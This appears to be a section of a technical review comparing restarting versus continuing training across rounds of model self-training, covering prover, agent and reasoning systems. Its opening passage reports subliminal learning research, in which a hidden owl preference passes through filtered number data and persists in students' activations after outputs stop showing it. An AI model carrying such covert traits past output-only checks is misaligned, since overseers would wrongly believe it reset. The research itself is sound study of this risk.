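Vo and colleagues extended subliminal learning from one step to ten. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples each until every copy named the owl in every test answer. Each of these teachers then continued 30,000 number sequences, and a filter kept only outputs made of digits and punctuation. They used LoRA to train a student on the filtered outputs, starting from the original model rather than the previous student's weights, and each student then generated the numbers for the next.

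The share of answers that mentioned an owl fell from 100% in the teachers to 55.6% in the first students and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned one in 300 answers. A partial fit predicts this decline when no filter favours the trait, though the decline was slow. Each round of students kept about 86% of the previous round's rate between rounds one and five, and about 93% between rounds five and ten. Under the one-dimensional model, the fraction kept per round would have stayed the same. Ten rounds are too few to tell whether the trait eventually disappears or settles above zero.

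The researchers also measured how far each student's internal activations had moved in the direction associated with the teachers' owl preference. In the tenth round, this shift was still 58% of the teachers' in one of the later layers, so it had fallen much less than the behaviour. When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the short instruction that precedes a conversation, the tenth-round students never mentioned owls, but the shift stayed positive on every question. Adding a student's internal shift to the original model made it name owls in 19% of answers, even without the system prompt. Someone who checked only outputs could therefore wrongly conclude that a restarted model had returned to the base.

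These three chains are not typical, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the teachers for the unusually large share of their outputs that passed the filter. That share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5% across eight teachers that differed only in their random seeds. In one chain where very little passed, the trait died out. They did not run a chain that kept its weights from one round to the next, but they propose one that continues with preference optimisation, to test whether the trait would then grow instead of fading.

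## Practice in working systems

People who build self-training systems rarely test how the starting checkpoint alone affects results. They choose one, sometimes briefly explain why, and report the finished system's performance. Their reports still show how much data and training a restart needs. One system continues training the current model while scores improve and restarts from the base model when they stall.

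### A prover that restarts when scores stall

*Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes BFS-Prover-V2, a language model that proves theorems in Lean. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The model writes one command, called a tactic, at a time. Each tactic carries out a step such as simplifying an expression, and Lean returns whatever remains to prove. A search program tries several tactics at each point and follows the most promising branches.

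The training set has about 3 million problems, and each round runs roughly 10 million searches. The filter first keeps only the steps that belong to a completed proof. It then ranks them by the negative logarithm of the probability the prover assigned them, so a step with probability 0.95 scores 0.05 and one with probability 0.001 scores 6.9. Xin and colleagues discard the steps with the lowest and highest scores. They argue that the model has already learned the most predictable steps, and that the most surprising ones are usually clumsy, such as a powerful tactic with needless parameters on a simple problem. In an ordinary round, fine-tuning continues from the current best checkpoint.

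After a number of rounds, scores level off on miniF2F, a set of competition problems written in Lean. Xin and colleagues then carry out what they call a "soft reset":

1. The best prover solves the problems from all past rounds again, often with shorter and more direct proofs than before.
2. A stricter version of the filter discards a much larger share of the steps.
3. The remaining steps replace the entire training set, and a fresh copy of a general pretrained model trains on them.

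The new model initially scores lower than the prover it replaces, but it quickly exceeds the previous best score once the ordinary loop resumes. The final prover with 7 billion parameters solved 82.4% of the miniF2F test problems, compared with 73.0% for the first version of the system. A version with 32 billion parameters solved 86.1%, and adding a separate planning model raised this to 95.1%.

Xin and colleagues think the prover plateaus because it comes to favour certain tactics and strategies, gets very good at solving problems with them, and stops finding the new approaches that harder problems need. In their view, the reset removes some of these habits and makes the model explore more. The plateau resembles the poor generalisation of warm-started networks. The main text does not report how varied the tactics were before and after a reset.

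The restart's share of the improvement is also unknown, because the reset also changes the proofs, the filter and the training schedule. An ordinary round makes one pass over its data with a learning rate that starts at 0.000005. A reset makes three passes, starting at 0.00002. A reset gives each example about twelve times as much training, measured as passes multiplied by average learning rate. To isolate the restart, Xin and colleagues would have needed another run that continued from the stalled prover with the same cleaned data and schedule, but the main text describes no such run.

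The restart alone may not remove an entrenched style. The stalled prover writes all the proofs in the new training set, and they reflect its preference for certain tactics, so a pretrained model that fit them exactly would learn the same preferences. The stricter filter may weaken these preferences more than the restart does, since it removes the steps in which the prover was most confident, which presumably include many of its habitual ones. The restart could still help if the new model did not fully fit the proofs, or if the old weights had become hard to train further. The initial drop in scores is consistent with an incomplete fit, but a smaller training set could also cause it.

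Xin and colleagues also retrain from the base model when a round yields a very large amount of new data, even if scores are still rising. They do not explain this second rule. The reason may be that so much data makes a restart practical.

### Restarting in every round

*EE-MCP* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states most clearly that restarting prevents errors from piling up. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that can read screenshots, to operate desktop programs. The model can click and type like a person or call a program's functions directly through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between models and software. In each round, a language model judges the agent's attempts, and the system writes new tasks that target the agent's weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, demonstrates these tasks. The researchers then start again from the original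 model and fine-tune it on the new demonstrations together with those from earlier rounds.

He and colleagues call the reset critical for "preventing error accumulation", but their results do not include a run that continued from the previous weights. They keep the old demonstrations for a different purpose, to stop the agent from forgetting earlier tasks.

On 45 tasks in the Chrome browser, the pass rate rose from 60.0% to 77.8% after one round, and neither of the next two rounds beat that score. Before the first round, the model had scored the same as the untrained baseline, so a run that continued training instead of restarting would apparently have begun that round from the same weights. The main improvement therefore can't show whether restarting helps.

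This is also a special case because at least 44 of the 79 examples in the final training set came from Claude. Claude's demonstrations can't contain the agent's own mistakes, so a restart erases more of those mistakes here than it would if the agent had written all its own training data. However, the demonstrations can also do harm. The pass rate on 30 tasks in the code editor VS Code fell from 53.3% to 43.3%, which He and colleagues attribute to differences between Claude's behaviour and the agent's. A restart doesn't remove that problem, because the same demonstrations stay in the training set.

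In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) also restarted every round. They trained models to write formal specifications, precise Lean statements of what a program should do. The filter accepts an output if it compiles, passes its test cases and satisfies language-model judges. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B from its original weights on all the samples collected so far, then added newly accepted outputs. The first two rounds sampled from the same model, fine-tuned on problems from the website LeetCode, and only the third sampled from a model that had learned from earlier rounds. The description of the loop gives no reason for the restart.

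The share of specification problems the model solved within four attempts rose from 30.7% to 39.3% and then 47.3% as the training set grew. On the related task of writing the program itself, the share rose from 38.0% to 52.0% and then fell to 48.7%.

Wang and colleagues also tested the general abilities of their final fine-tuned model, which had gone through a single training run from the original weights. Its score fell from the original model's 84.1% to 31.0% on AIME 25, a set of competition mathematics problems. It also fell from 84.5% to 62.9% on GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, and from 92.5% to 79.0% on HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval. Restarting may give little protection against such losses, since these happened within one run. A model trained continuously across rounds might have done better or worse.

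The training data probably caused much of the loss. About two-thirds of the 19,492 samples came from a pipeline of other models, chiefly Kimi-K3, and Wang and colleagues had shortened the reasoning in them. A model that learns to reason briefly about specifications may also reason too briefly about competition mathematics. Singh and colleagues found no major degradation on BIG-Bench Hard when the model wrote all its own training data. Such data is closer to what the model already produces.

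Reinforcement learning that continued from the fine-tuned checkpoint recovered 72% of the performance lost on AIME 25 and about half of that lost on GPQA-Diamond. After this further training, the model was closer to its original general performance than it had been immediately after a restart.

### Continuing from the latest weights

Systems that never restart can also improve for several rounds. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to shorten Lean proofs. Automated provers often write correct proofs that are thousands of lines long, but few of these are available paired with shorter versions. They began with 145,000 machine-written proofs. In each round, the latest model wrote four shorter candidates for every proof, and Lean checked that they were valid. The shortest valid candidate was added to the training set if it was at least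 20% shorter than the original. The model that wrote the candidates was then fine-tuned further, and the next round started from the shortened proofs.

Gu and colleagues describe their method as similar to STaR, but unlike STaR, it does not restart from the base model. They give no reason for this difference when describing the method. The table shows the average reduction in proof length on miniF2F for one attempt and for the best of 32.

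| Training | One attempt | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 17.6% | 56.2% |
| Round 1 | 33.4% | 67.0% |
| Round 2 | 45.1% | 70.6% |
| Round 3 | 49.0% | 72.3% |
| Reinforcement learning after round 2 | 63.6% | 70.9% |

On harder university-level problems, the reduction also grew in every round, from 3.9% to 8.2% for one attempt. The best of 32 attempts improved throughout, which would have been unlikely if the continuing run had lost much of its variety. Only reinforcement learning showed the sign of lost variety, gaining far more on one attempt than on 32. Three rounds are too few to rule out a later plateau like the one in BFS-Prover-V2.

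*Think, Prune, Train, Improve* also fine-tunes each round's model from the previous one instead of restarting from the base model, using 2,000 new solutions to GSM8K problems. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, solved 41.9% of test problems on the first attempt before training, and 52.5%, 56.0%, 56.9% and 57.6% after successive rounds. The share it solved at least once in 20 attempts rose from 76.0% to 83.0% in the first round and then barely changed. Costello and colleagues interpret this pattern as a mild narrowing towards confident answers, which they consider acceptable in mathematics, where correctness matters more than variety.

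### Returning to the base in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, used restarts on a much larger scale. The developers first applied reinforcement learning directly to their pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and named the result R1-Zero. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they then sampled reasoning from R1-Zero, filtered it heavily and fine-tuned V3-Base on the remaining samples. Reinforcement learning on this fine-tuned model produced an intermediate model, which generated about 600,000 reasoning samples for a second stage of fine-tuning.

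Accounts differ on which weights R1's second fine-tuning stage started from. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) says it "starts anew from the DeepSeek-V3-base model", and *VERIRL* (2025), a paper on generating hardware code, agrees. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later versions cover R1, says the fine-tuning continued from the intermediate model. The developers' report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes R1 as trained on top of V3-Base, which is compatible with both versions. The first version is more likely, since two accounts agree on it and one of them points out the fresh start. If it is right, both fine-tuning stages started from V3-Base, with R1-Zero as a sampler for the first and the intermediate model as the sampler for the second. A final stage of reinforcement learning then continued from the fine-tuned checkpoint.

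The longer pipeline was meant partly to fix faults in R1-Zero, whose answers were hard to read and mixed languages. The developers suspect that the mixing may have arisen because the pretraining data was mostly Chinese and English and no reward favored keeping to one language. If so, the tendency came from the base model, and returning to V3-Base could not fix it alone. The heavy filtering of R1-Zero's samples and a reward for consistent language would then be more plausible remedies than the restart.

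The second fine-tuning stage also included about 200,000 examples unrelated to reasoning, some from the instruction data for an earlier chat model. Restarting from a pretrained model discards everything that later training added, including ordinary conversational ability, so the developers have to restore all of it through the training set.

### The cost of relearning

A restarted model has to learn the gains from earlier rounds again from text, and the published training schedules reflect this.

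| Type of round | Starting checkpoint | Passes over the data | Initial or peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xin and colleagues, ordinary round | previous model | 1 | 0.000005 |
| *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, Gemma models | previous model | 1 | 0.000001 |
| Xin and colleagues, soft reset | base model | 3 | 0.00002 |
| Wang and colleagues, every round | base model | 3 | 0.00001 |

Learning rates are not strictly comparable across different models, but the two schedules for BFS-Prover-V2 come from one system and show the same pattern.

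In the one-dimensional model from earlier sections, a restart with light training would fail. If each round covers 20% of the distance to a target one unit beyond the sampler, a continuing run advances 0.8 units in four rounds, while a restarted run can never get more than 0.25 units from the base model. Training twelve times as much on the same data would cover about 93% of the distance and raise that limit to about 13.6 units. The extra training makes the restart useful, but it also weakens the pull towards the base model.

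If nobody kept or regenerated samples of a skill, the restarted model learns that skill only to the extent that other samples teach it. A model that continues training may still have the skill in its weights, unless later training has overwritten it. BFS-Prover-V2 therefore has to solve its past problems again before a reset, which adds a large amount of search to training.

Restarts that train on all the data collected so far need more training each round. If every round adds the same number of samples, K rounds of restarting require (K + 1)/2 times as much training as K continuing rounds that each use only the new samples. The ratio is 2 for three rounds and 5.5 for ten. Wang and colleagues trained on 7,993, then 11,811, then 19,492 samples, or 39,296 in total for one pass over each round's data. A continuing run that used only the new samples each round would have needed 19,492, about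 half as many.

Restarting makes it easy to change the model or the data. A lab can't load the weights of a 7-billion-parameter prover into a 32-billion-parameter model, but it can train the larger model on the smaller one's proofs. Wang and colleagues used their samples to train Qwen3.5-9B as well as the 27-billion-parameter model that had helped to write them. The smaller model's success rate on specifications, given four attempts at each, rose from 0.7% to 24.3%. Researchers can also delete samples they find to be faulty and retrain from the base model, whereas a model trained continuously from round to round has already learned from them.

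### How accumulated data confounds the comparison

Keeping the samples from every round is the simplest way to give a restarted model enough data to relearn from. A model that continues training needs the old samples less because it has already learned from them. Restarting is therefore often combined with accumulating data, as in *EE-MCP* and *AuXSpec*. Comparing this combination with a continuing run that uses only new data changes both the starting model and the training data at once.

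Training set size can make results hard to interpret. When Costello and colleagues kept solutions from every round, scores improved, but the extra data could have explained the gain, so they used fixed-size training sets in their main runs.

Their other experiments suggest that more data alone would not have been enough. A single round of training on the base model's own filtered solutions scored 52.5% with 2,000 examples, 54.8% with 4,000 and 51.6% with 6,000. Three successive rounds of 2,000, in which the model also saw 6,000 examples in total, scored 56.9%. The test had 500 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the gap of about five points at 6,000 examples suggests that the improved samplers helped.

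Accumulated data also affect drift, even with an exact fit. Suppose again that the filter places each round's target one unit beyond the sampler, and that each round contributes an equal number of samples. If training uses only the newest samples, the policy moves one unit per round. If it uses all of them, the target is the average over all the rounds so far, including the first, which the base model wrote. The policy's position after round t is then

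θ_t = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t.

| Round | Newest samples only | All samples so far |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 50 | 4.5 |

The starting checkpoint has no effect on these numbers because the fit is exact. The sum has no upper limit, so accumulated data do not strictly anchor the policy, but they slow its drift so much that an experiment would have difficulty distinguishing the two. A researcher who compared a restarted run on all the data with a continuing run on new data could easily attribute the reduced drift to the restart when it came from the old samples.

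When other models generated much of the data, as in *AuXSpec* and *EE-MCP*, the old samples pull the policy towards those models' behaviour instead of the base model's. The policy could then be stable but far from where it began.

A clean test would need four runs, starting from either the base model or the latest checkpoint and training on either new samples only or all samples so far. Each run would need enough training for a restarted model to catch up. Singh and colleagues ran the two that use only new samples. The two that accumulate samples would show whether restarting still improves transfer when the training set already includes the old ones.
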